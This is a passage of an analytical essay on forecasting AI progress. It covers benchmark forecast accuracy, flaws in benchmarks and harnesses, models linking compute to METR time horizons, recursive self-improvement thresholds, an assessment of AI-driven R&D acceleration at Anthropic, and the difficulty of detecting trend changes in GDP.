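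All of these forecasters knew about Minerva, which made the task easier. Steinhardt had also listed the improvements he expected, such as larger models and better prompting, and estimated how many points each would add. He correctly identified most of the sources of improvement but forgot that larger models are usually trained on more data too.

A larger tournament in 2022 asked 169 people about MATH and MMLU in 2024, among many other questions. Some were experts in the field, and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what then happened:

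| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Events with a probability of 20% should happen a fifth of the time, so none of the experts' figures is strong evidence of poor forecasting by itself. The superforecasters' average of 9.7% looks worse. But the four outcomes are not independent, because faster-than-expected improvement in language models could have produced all of them. The superforecasters also overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in cutting the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

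### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which 421 people forecast the best scores on five benchmarks about a year ahead. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real projects, OSWorld has simple tasks on a computer desktop, and Cybench has problems from security competitions. RE-Bench has machine learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and human expert performance gets 1.

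| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |

The starting scores for FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench include those of OpenAI's o3, which the company announced during the survey. This timing partly explains why the FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect. The median forecast was about 30% below the outcome among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. On Cybench, many respondents thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability, and some reasoned from how hard the problems looked instead of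 extending the trend.

Participants could add a range they thought 80% likely to contain the outcome. Leaving out OSWorld, whose outcome Epoch AI later revised, 80% of these ranges contained it. This is the share good calibration would produce, but it comes from only four outcomes and from the minority of participants who gave a valid range. The respondents were also not typical experts. Most had come through the posts on X and the newsletter of the AI Digest, which ran the survey, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Respondents who gave later dates forecast the benchmarks about equally well. Both groups did poorly at forecasting the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached an annualised $30.4 billion against a median forecast of $16 billion.

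*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes month by month how AI might develop, with checkable figures, predicted faster progress than occurred. Its creators' own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted.

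The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the AI Futures Project averaged by category to keep them from dominating the result. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The grade for a single prediction can also depend on which version of the forecast is used. METR's time horizon at 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the scenario's underlying model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph, which contained an error.

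### Expert panels and the forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts from a late 2025 survey about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

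A reader of the report pointed out that this score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The leading models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 was therefore equivalent to about two problems. The set of problems changes over time, but the forecast question uses the best score on any version, so luck can raise the outcome but not lower it. A model that could solve 20% of such problems would get five or more out of 15 right about 16% of the time. If four such models were tested and their results were independent, there would be an even chance that at least one would score that high. GPT-5.2 has beaten the 2026 forecast, but its score is weak evidence that ability is five years ahead of what experts expected.

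In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a starting value of 1.5 hours and median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The public's forecast was already too low, and those of the experts and superforecasters were only 18 and 24 minutes above the new value, with almost eight months of the year left.

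Starting from 1.5 hours at the survey's launch, METR's old seven-month doubling time gives 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, which matches the median expert's forecast. The faster rate measured since 2023 gives 5.8 hours. The seven-month trend reaches eight hours in September 2027, but the median expert gave even odds that a model would reach eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028. The experts seem to have expected growth to slow sharply after 2026, and that forecast is still unresolved.

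A METR researcher who knew the data well made similar errors. In mid-January 2026, the researcher made forecasts for the year, and a month later wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

### Extrapolation compared with expert judgment

Outside AI, simple extrapolation has a good record against experts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 28,000 predictions from 284 experts for his study of political judgment. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* reports that the average expert did slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same.

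The 2022 tournament had a similar result. Individual forecasters did not beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend, and even the median of all forecasters did not beat the trend rule. But the Forecasting Research Institute pooled all 38 settled questions, including some on nuclear weapons, climate technology and pathogens. It notes that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. AI benchmarks are neither, so the pooled result does not show which method works better for them.

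On the four benchmarks in the 2025 survey that were scored in percent, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average, while assuming no change from the starting scores in the table would have missed by 30. Nobody registered a mechanical trend forecast alongside the survey, and for some of the benchmarks it is unclear what such a forecast would have been. The best FrontierMath score had risen from 2% to 24% within a month of the benchmark's release. A straight line through those two scores passes 100% in less than four more months, and a line through their log-odds reaches almost 99% after two more months. No other trend was available, and the people who guessed 40% had to disregard this one.

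MATH in 2021 was a harder case because models had made little progress on it. Assuming no change would have given a forecast of 6.9% for 2022, slightly less accurate than the 12.7% from Hypermind's forecasters. Extrapolation is a serious alternative to forecasters' judgment only where a measure has several years of data, as the time horizon does. The panel's eight-hour forecast for the time horizon will provide a proper test.

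### What makes a forecast resolvable

A forecast of "the best score on FrontierMath at the end of 2025" leaves out details needed to resolve it: which problems count, how answers are marked, how much time and computing the model may use, what software connects it to the test, and by when the result must be public. A different choice on any of these can change the score by more than the forecast error.

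In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect model could have scored only 58% on the old version. Some errors were probably less serious, but nobody who forecast the score in 2025 knew the highest possible score. The 40% forecast and the 40.7% outcome were both for the faulty version, so the forecast correctly predicted the score, even if the score misstated mathematical ability.

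The correction causes more trouble for forecasts that were still open. In July 2025, Tier 4, the hardest part, had 50 problems, and the best model scored about 5%. The corrected set has 43, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Suppose someone had predicted in 2025 that a model would reach 90% on Tier 4 by the end of 2026. A judge would have to use either the original set, whose known errors may have put 90% out of reach, or the corrected set, which did not exist at the time of the prediction.

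OSWorld's maintainers replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the survey year, without giving the benchmark a new version number. About a tenth of the tasks also rely on live websites. The same model could therefore score differently in December than in January.

On SWE-bench Verified, the fault was in the scoring. A solution counts only if the model's code passes a set of tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved every problem correctly but failed all the flawed tests would score about 84%.

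Both *AI 2027*'s forecast of 85% and the survey's median of 88% were above that level. Faulty problems in the test may therefore partly explain the slow progress that surprised forecasters in 2025. Epoch AI had considered this explanation and doubted it, because earlier analyses had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. The 84% is not a strict limit, since the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise scores without any gain in skill. Because one flaw lowers scores and the other raises them, nobody can say what an accurate score at the end of 2025 would have been.

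The rules on permitted tools and data can matter as much as the marking. A few weeks after the June 2023 deadline for MATH, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code reached 84.3%, almost 15 points above the best score Steinhardt had accepted. One reader argued that nothing in the Metaculus question excluded it. Another replied that the benchmark's rules had always assumed no calculator, because a short program can solve many of the problems by trying every possible answer.

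For a similar reason, a forecast needs to specify the budget, including how many attempts the model gets at each problem. A model with a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. Counting the best of five can therefore nearly double its score with no improvement in the model.

Test software produced the widest gap in scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the day of its release in September 2026 with two harnesses, the programs that pass information between a model and a test. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

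The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March. The rise from there to 62.7% is 5.8 in log-odds, and switching the harness adds 6.4. Log-odds are very sensitive to small differences between scores near 100%, but on this measure the choice of software mattered about as much as six months of progress. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies, while OpenAI describes the benchmark as saturated. Both figures are reasonable, one as a measure of the model under common conditions and the other as a measure of the best system that someone can build with it. A forecast that a model would pass 80% in 2026 had come true on one harness but not yet on the other.

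A forecasting question should also specify whether the model, the test or the publication has to come before the deadline, and who has to run the test. *AI 2027* said "mid-2025", and its creators counted a model released on 5 August. The survey's outcome for RE-Bench came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, because no one had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have done better.

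Forecasts without a benchmark are even harder to settle. The METR researcher had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, and in August thought the prediction had clearly failed. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that the outcome was more ambiguous on a closer look.

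## Forecasting from the calendar or from investment in computing

A forecaster who extends METR's time horizon by its seven-month doubling time treats time as the cause of progress. But companies achieved that progress by using rapidly growing amounts of computing power, and they may be unable to keep the growth up. The alternative is to forecast computing power first, then use it to forecast the horizon. Both methods fit the record from 2019 to 2025, when horizons and computing power each grew steadily. Their forecasts can differ by years once spending slows or AI starts to speed up its own development.

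### From computing power to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two observations about those years. The time horizon grew at a constant rate, and so did the computing power that companies used for research and development. They then make two assumptions. The first is that a model's horizon, Y, depends on its training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, A:

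Y = F(A × C)

If A doubles, a developer needs half the training compute for the same result. The second assumption is that developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing power, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That ratio is constant only if its numerator and denominator grow equally fast. If E grows at a rate g, the numerator grows at λ × g and the denominator grows at β times the growth rate of A, so the growth rate of A settles at (λ/β) × g. If algorithms improve faster than that for a while, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the number of experiments, and progress slows back toward that rate.

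Now suppose that a 1% rise in A × C lengthens the horizon by γ percent. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total computing power, both grow at g, and

growth of the horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The horizon's growth rate and g were both constant in the data, so γ must have been constant too. The horizon's growth rate is then a fixed multiple of g, the growth rate of computing power. Because these rates are logarithmic, halving g means computing power grows twofold a year instead of fourfold. The horizon would then double every 14 months instead of every seven.

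The proportionality depends on the second assumption, which the two observations cannot test. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% range from twofold to 37-fold. If algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year regardless of spending on experiments, fourfold annual growth in training compute and their estimate of 0.45 for γ would still give the observed doubling time of seven months. Halving the growth of training compute would then lengthen the horizon's doubling time only to 9.4 months.

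The second equation also leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues add human staff as an input, halving the growth of computing power lowers the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They do not add AI systems that do research, so their model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development without more computing power.

### A test on two families of models

Testing whether γ is constant requires models that differ in training compute but not in algorithms. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes trained in much the same way. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually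 does.

A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after each combination of model family and benchmark was given its own starting level. The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest short of data. Correcting for that raised the share explained to 95% and gave a slope of about 0.45. At that slope, ten times the training compute with unchanged algorithms makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

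The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of training compute, but it uses only 30 data points from two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive. It also tests only the first equation. The two ways of forecasting differ on whether algorithms improve through experiments or with the passing of time, and comparing models that use the same algorithms cannot show which is right.

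### OpenAI's spending plan and the seven-year delay

To turn the theory into dates, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's computing power from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For later years they used OpenAI's own spending forecast through 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep rising at its past rate, and that growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, computing power grows at close to its past rate until about 2028, then more slowly.

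In their model, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests. The delay is longer for the harder milestone because more of the progress has to happen at the slower rate. For example, if growth falls to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 arrives two years late, and one due at the start of 2030 arrives four years late.

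The delays also depend on γ staying constant. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as models get larger, which fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

OpenAI's forecast is more than a year old. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the company's spending on computing was tripling each year. That rate is compatible with fast growth until 2028 but cannot confirm a slowdown afterwards. Time horizons, meanwhile, are ahead of the projection. On its new tasks, METR measured a time horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, time horizons would reach a work month (167 hours) in late 2027, before the slowdown is due. At 80% reliability, METR measured about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Reaching a work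 month from there requires nearly six doublings, which would take until mid-2029 at the old pace but only until early 2028 at one doubling every four months. The seven-year delay could therefore shrink to almost nothing if the recent pace lasts another year and a half.

That recent pace is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality. If fourfold annual growth in computing power made the horizon double every seven months, a doubling every 3.6 months would need growth of about 15-fold a year, but OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold. Something else must have changed. It may have been the return on training compute once developers learned to train models to reason, or the help that researchers get from AI.

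### The case for the calendar

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, combines both methods in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model starts with METR's trend in calendar time and a guess at the horizon an AI system would need to replace a company's entire coding staff. It converts dates into effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) to estimate how much such a system would require. It then simulates how soon computing power, researchers and AI assistance will supply that amount. Slower growth in computing power or staff slows the trend, and automated research speeds it up. Users can also make each doubling of the horizon easier than the last, on the argument that a system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

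Several of these inputs are guesses. Thresholds for automated coding mentioned in discussion of the model ranged from a horizon of three years to one of 125 years. The gap is 5.4 doublings, which would take about three years at the old pace. The project's modelling choices matter as much. Its new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did, mainly because the project changed how it modelled automated research, not because of new data.

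One commenter on the model objected to measuring progress against effective compute. The commenter agreed that a complete halt in investment or a massive speed-up from AI would break METR's trend, but argued that otherwise a straight line over calendar time would forecast better than a model that adjusts for slower investment. The commenter's best guess was that anyone who had tried such adjustments on semiconductors in 1990 would have made bad predictions.

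The evidence was a set of plots that the commenter had asked Claude to make. Up to 2010, transistor progress followed the industry's annual revenue and investment rather poorly. It followed cumulative investment much better, and the calendar slightly better still. Delaying the investment figures by three years made no important difference.

Another participant asked why a moderate change in investment would not alter the trend somewhat if a massive one would break it. The commenter answered that progress may depend heavily on sequential steps, which extra money cannot speed up much. Many other factors also speed or slow progress, since some problems get harder, some get easier, and better chips help engineers design the next ones. On this view, these effects roughly cancel unless one of them becomes very large.

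The small advantage of the calendar over cumulative investment is weak evidence, because a running total grows so steadily that it is hard to distinguish from the calendar, as with Wright's law and Moore's law. The poor fit of annual investment is stronger evidence, because it suggests that transistor progress did not rise and fall with spending. But an input model also predicts that short swings in spending will barely show. In Whitfill and colleagues' second equation, the growth rate of algorithms moves halfway to its new level in roughly the doubling time of computing power divided by λ. If computing power doubles every year and λ is one half, that takes two years, by which time a dip in spending may be over, though a lasting slowdown would eventually show.

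No one ran the 1990 forecast either. The plots compare how well each variable fits the whole period to 2010, but that forecast would use only data up to 1990 and would also have to predict investment. The commenter expected cumulative investment to do better after 2010, but thought the only reason would be that companies invested less once Moore's law was failing. If so, progress also affects investment, and a forecaster who treats spending as the cause will misread some of the correlation.

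More spending also affects chips and AI models differently. Training a larger Llama with the same algorithms lengthens its time horizon, whereas spending twice as much on an existing chip design does not shrink its transistors. Part of AI progress therefore depends directly on computing power, and the reply is right that a moderate slowdown in computing growth should slow that part. Forecasting from the calendar is easiest to defend for the other part, the improvement of algorithms.

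### When AI helps to build AI

The opposite risk is that AI improves its own algorithms so quickly that both methods forecast too little. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong that feedback has to be. Whitfill is among the co-authors, and the paper again assumes that ideas get harder to find, but this time more capable AI adds to research effort. Progress is self-sustaining if it keeps accelerating with no growth in staff, computing power or any other outside input. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

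- the return to research, meaning the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the rise in the ECI from better algorithms, in points per unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They put the third number at 6.5, so the middle number must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that value, a 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points to the ECI, which raises research effort by 1%. That increase is just enough to keep algorithms improving as ideas get harder to find.

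Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and the best Claude model scored 16 points higher than the one available when coding agents were new and had no proven benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey answer is very likely too high, which would put the feedback further below the threshold, but they also expect the effect of each point to be growing. In May 2026, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on an earlier staff survey, citing its small sample, its framing and how hard it is for people to judge their own speed-up.

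The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues include a figure from Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. Using tenfold instead of threefold raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

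An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that part to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples and leave the rest to people.

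Computing power could also limit AI progress. Some algorithms help only in large training runs, and in the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, further improvements to algorithms don't help until a company has enough computing power to use them. The 15% calculation doesn't include this effect. If the effect is large, slower growth in computing power would slow AI progress even at a company with excellent automated researchers.

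### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether such feedback has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studying internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025.

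The most direct measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI. The charts site Globaia reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the ratio of the two rates as 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, mostly through helping human researchers, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

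The estimate is sensitive to the choice of data. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and only 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The 1.4 estimate would be better if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and has since been catching up, but too low if the rivals' earlier models were more closely tuned to these benchmarks.

Staff reports suggest a much larger effect, but they measure employees' own estimates of their productivity. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive on average as they would be unaided, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. If research effort had doubled between those two models, it would have passed the 15% threshold unless the newer model scored at least five points higher. But progress at the company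 only doubled over the whole period, so most of the reported gain either did not exist or did not lead to better models.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. Cunningham and Whitfill also worked on the assessment, so it is not independent of the economic model.

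The same scores can be read in three ways, which lead to very different forecasts. The first is that the level jumped once, with the Mythos models, while the underlying pace stayed the same. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that the public models alone could support this reading but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule it out. The second is that the pace has doubled and will now hold. The third is that each gain is speeding up the next, so the pace will keep rising. The AI Futures Project adopted the third reading when it put METR's estimate into its model in November 2026. According to Globaia, the model projected that 2027 would bring as much progress as four to five years at the old pace. All six forecasters behind the update now expect an AI that matches the best human researchers in 2027. Three months earlier, even the most bullish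 of them had put the chance of a pace as fast as METR's estimate below 4%.

### Telling the forecasts apart

Progress in 2027 should show which of the three readings is right. On Anthropic's index, a year at the old pace would add about 15 points, a year at the doubled pace would add 29, and a year with a feedback loop as strong as the one in the AI Futures model would add 60 to 75. These differences are large enough to detect even with considerable measurement error.

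Globaia gives a record ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, five or six points above the line that Epoch AI had fitted to reasoning models up to September. That is more than twice as far from the line as any earlier record-setting reasoning model. But the same edition gives GPT-4 a score of 122 instead of 126, so part of the jump may come from Epoch AI recalculating the index.

Separating the calendar from investment takes a different observation: a lasting change in the growth of computing power, with time horizons measured before and after it. Suppose growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year while the horizon was doubling every seven months. Once algorithms had adjusted, the forecasts would be:

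| What drives the horizon | New doubling time | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, which also drives algorithms | 14 months | 3.3x |
| Computing power and human researchers | 12.7 months | 3.7x |
| Computing power, with algorithms improving by the calendar | 9.4 months | 5.9x |
| The calendar alone | 7 months | 10.8x |

After two years, the first and last forecasts differ by a factor of 3.3. METR's 95% range for a single model has been wider than that, so the test would need results from several models, as well as time for algorithms to adjust. It would also need the companies' figures for computing power, which they mostly don't publish. And if the horizon kept growing at the same rate, AI-assisted research might be making up for the missing computing power, so a forecaster would have to know how much of the research AI was doing before concluding that the calendar was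 the better basis for forecasts.

The reason for the slowdown matters too. If companies cut spending because progress had disappointed them, growth in horizons and computing power would slow together, whichever was driving the other. An electricity shortage would be a better test, as would the voluntary slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September 2026, because either would slow the growth of computing power for reasons unrelated to how well the models were improving.

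## Gross domestic product compared with technology trends

Forecasters often get the economy wrong, and people who extrapolate technology trends sometimes defend them as more predictable. Whether they are depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. A slowdown is easier to detect in the cost of a transistor, which fell so fast relative to its fluctuations that a 25% drop in its pace would show up in about 15 years. The same drop in economic growth could go undetected for 64 years. But the future level of gross domestic product (GDP) is easier to forecast. A ten-year GDP forecast should be within about 15% of the outcome, compared with a factor of 5.5 for transistor cost.

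### What GDP adds up

GDP is the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. "Final" means that the steel in a car isn't counted separately, because the car's price already includes it. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) adds up consumer spending (about 70% of the total), investment, government spending and exports, then subtracts imports, which Americans buy but do not produce. When a company fills a data centre with imported chips, investment and imports both rise, so the purchase itself adds little to GDP.

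Every dollar spent on final goods is also somebody's income, so BEA calculates a second total from wages, profits and other incomes. The two totals should be equal, but their estimates differ because they come from different data. For the second quarter of 2026, BEA (2026) at one point estimated growth of 1.5% from spending and 2.2% from incomes. These are annual rates, which show how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year.

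Prices are another source of error. In the same estimate, spending in current dollars grew 8.0%, and removing price increases left real growth of 1.5%. If BEA had overestimated the rise in prices by one percentage point, real growth would have been about 2.5%. Prices are especially hard to measure when quality changes. If an AI subscription costs the same as last year but does twice the work, the improvement raises measured real output only if statisticians count it as a fall in price.

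Recessions and government decisions cause much larger swings. GDP growth fell from 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.5% in the fourth, mainly because the federal government shut down, according to ARY News' *US fourth-quarter GDP growth revised lower to a 0.5% rate*. Growth in private domestic demand, which excludes government, trade and inventories, fell much less, from 2.9% to 1.8%. Anyone looking for a technology trend in GDP would have to separate it from the effects of such events.

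### How much past growth changes

BEA publishes three GDP estimates for each quarter, about one, two and three months after it ends. Many surveys and tax records arrive later, so the early estimates rely partly on extrapolated trends. Each September BEA revises several years at once. According to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), that year's update covered every quarter from the start of 2021. About every five years BEA also changes its definitions and methods and recalculates growth for earlier years.

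Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024), in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, compared early estimates for 1999 to 2022 with the latest ones. Early estimates of real quarterly growth were off by 1.2 points on average, and the third estimate was no more accurate than the second. Recent quarters have changed by almost as much:

| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
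|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

Quartz reports that lower exports, consumer spending, government spending and investment contributed to the first cut to the figure for the end of 2025. For early 2026, BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) attributes the first half-point increase mainly to a lower figure for imports. The second-quarter figure rose when BEA raised its estimates of investment, consumer spending and government spending. The third-quarter figures come from BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) and Revell's *US economy grew at a solid pace in third quarter* (2026).

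Errors in single quarters partly cancel over a year. According to BEA slides, the average size of revisions to yearly growth was 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points for 1983 to 2009. That is small compared with a recession, but the revisions did not fully cancel over time because they raised growth by nearly 0.2 points on average. An older BEA review found that early estimates correctly showed whether GDP was rising or falling 97% of the time, but whether growth was speeding up or slowing down only 72% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

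### Drift compared with volatility

A forecaster can tell that growth has slowed only if the slowdown is large compared with the usual fluctuations. If yearly changes have a volatility of K and are independent of each other, their average over n years has a standard error of K/√n. Suppose the drift μ falls by a quarter. The fall reaches two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, when

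μ/4 = 2K/√n, so n = 64 / (μ/K)²

The waiting time therefore depends only on the drift divided by the volatility, and doubling that ratio cuts the wait to a quarter.

The technology figures below come from Farmer and Lafond's data on 53 technologies. Fixler and colleagues report that GDP grew by an average of 4.62% a year from 1999 to 2022 in current dollars, which include inflation. Quarterly growth at annual rates had a standard deviation of 5.92 points. If quarters were independent, growth over a full year would have half that volatility, or about 3 points. The period includes 2020, when output collapsed in one quarter and rebounded in the next, so much of the quarterly swing cancelled out within the year. For real growth, the table uses round figures of 2% for both average growth and volatility.

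| Series | Drift | Volatility | Drift divided by volatility | Years to detect a one-quarter fall in the drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor cost | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2.1 | 15 |
| US GDP in current dollars | 0.046 | 0.030 | 1.6 | 26 |
| Cost of DRAM memory | 0.45 | 0.38 | 1.2 | 46 |
| Real GDP, round figures | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 64 |
| Cost of solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 144 |

Current-dollar GDP looks steadier than real GDP mostly because inflation adds to its growth. The result for real GDP depends heavily on the assumed volatility. If it were 3 points instead of 2, the wait would be 144 years, the same as for solar panels.

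Transistors are also an exceptional technology. In Farmer and Lafond's rounded figures, the ratio of drift to volatility is above 1 for 22 of the 53 technologies, exactly 1 for seven and below 1 for 24. Real GDP, with a ratio of about 1, is therefore about as steady as the median technology. Even this sample is biased in technology's favour, because Farmer and Lafond had dropped 13 series whose costs had not clearly fallen, all with ratios below 1. The data do not support a general claim that technology trends are steadier than economic growth.

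The waiting times are optimistic for two reasons. First, after 64 years, an actual one-quarter fall in GDP growth would have only an even chance of passing the threshold, because random variation is as likely to shrink the measured fall as to enlarge it. An 80% chance takes about twice as long. Second, the calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the old growth rate exactly. If the forecaster has to estimate it from past data, collecting new data doesn't reduce the error in that estimate. With 37 yearly changes in the old record, the wait for transistors rises from 15 years to 25. For GDP, 37 years of old data would never be enough, and even 150 years would raise the wait from 64 years to about 112.

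A change four times as large takes a sixteenth of the time to detect. If transistor costs stopped falling altogether, the change would pass the threshold within a year, and a complete end to economic growth would pass it in four years. Engineers noticed quickly when clock speeds stalled because the change was large.

### The level ten years ahead

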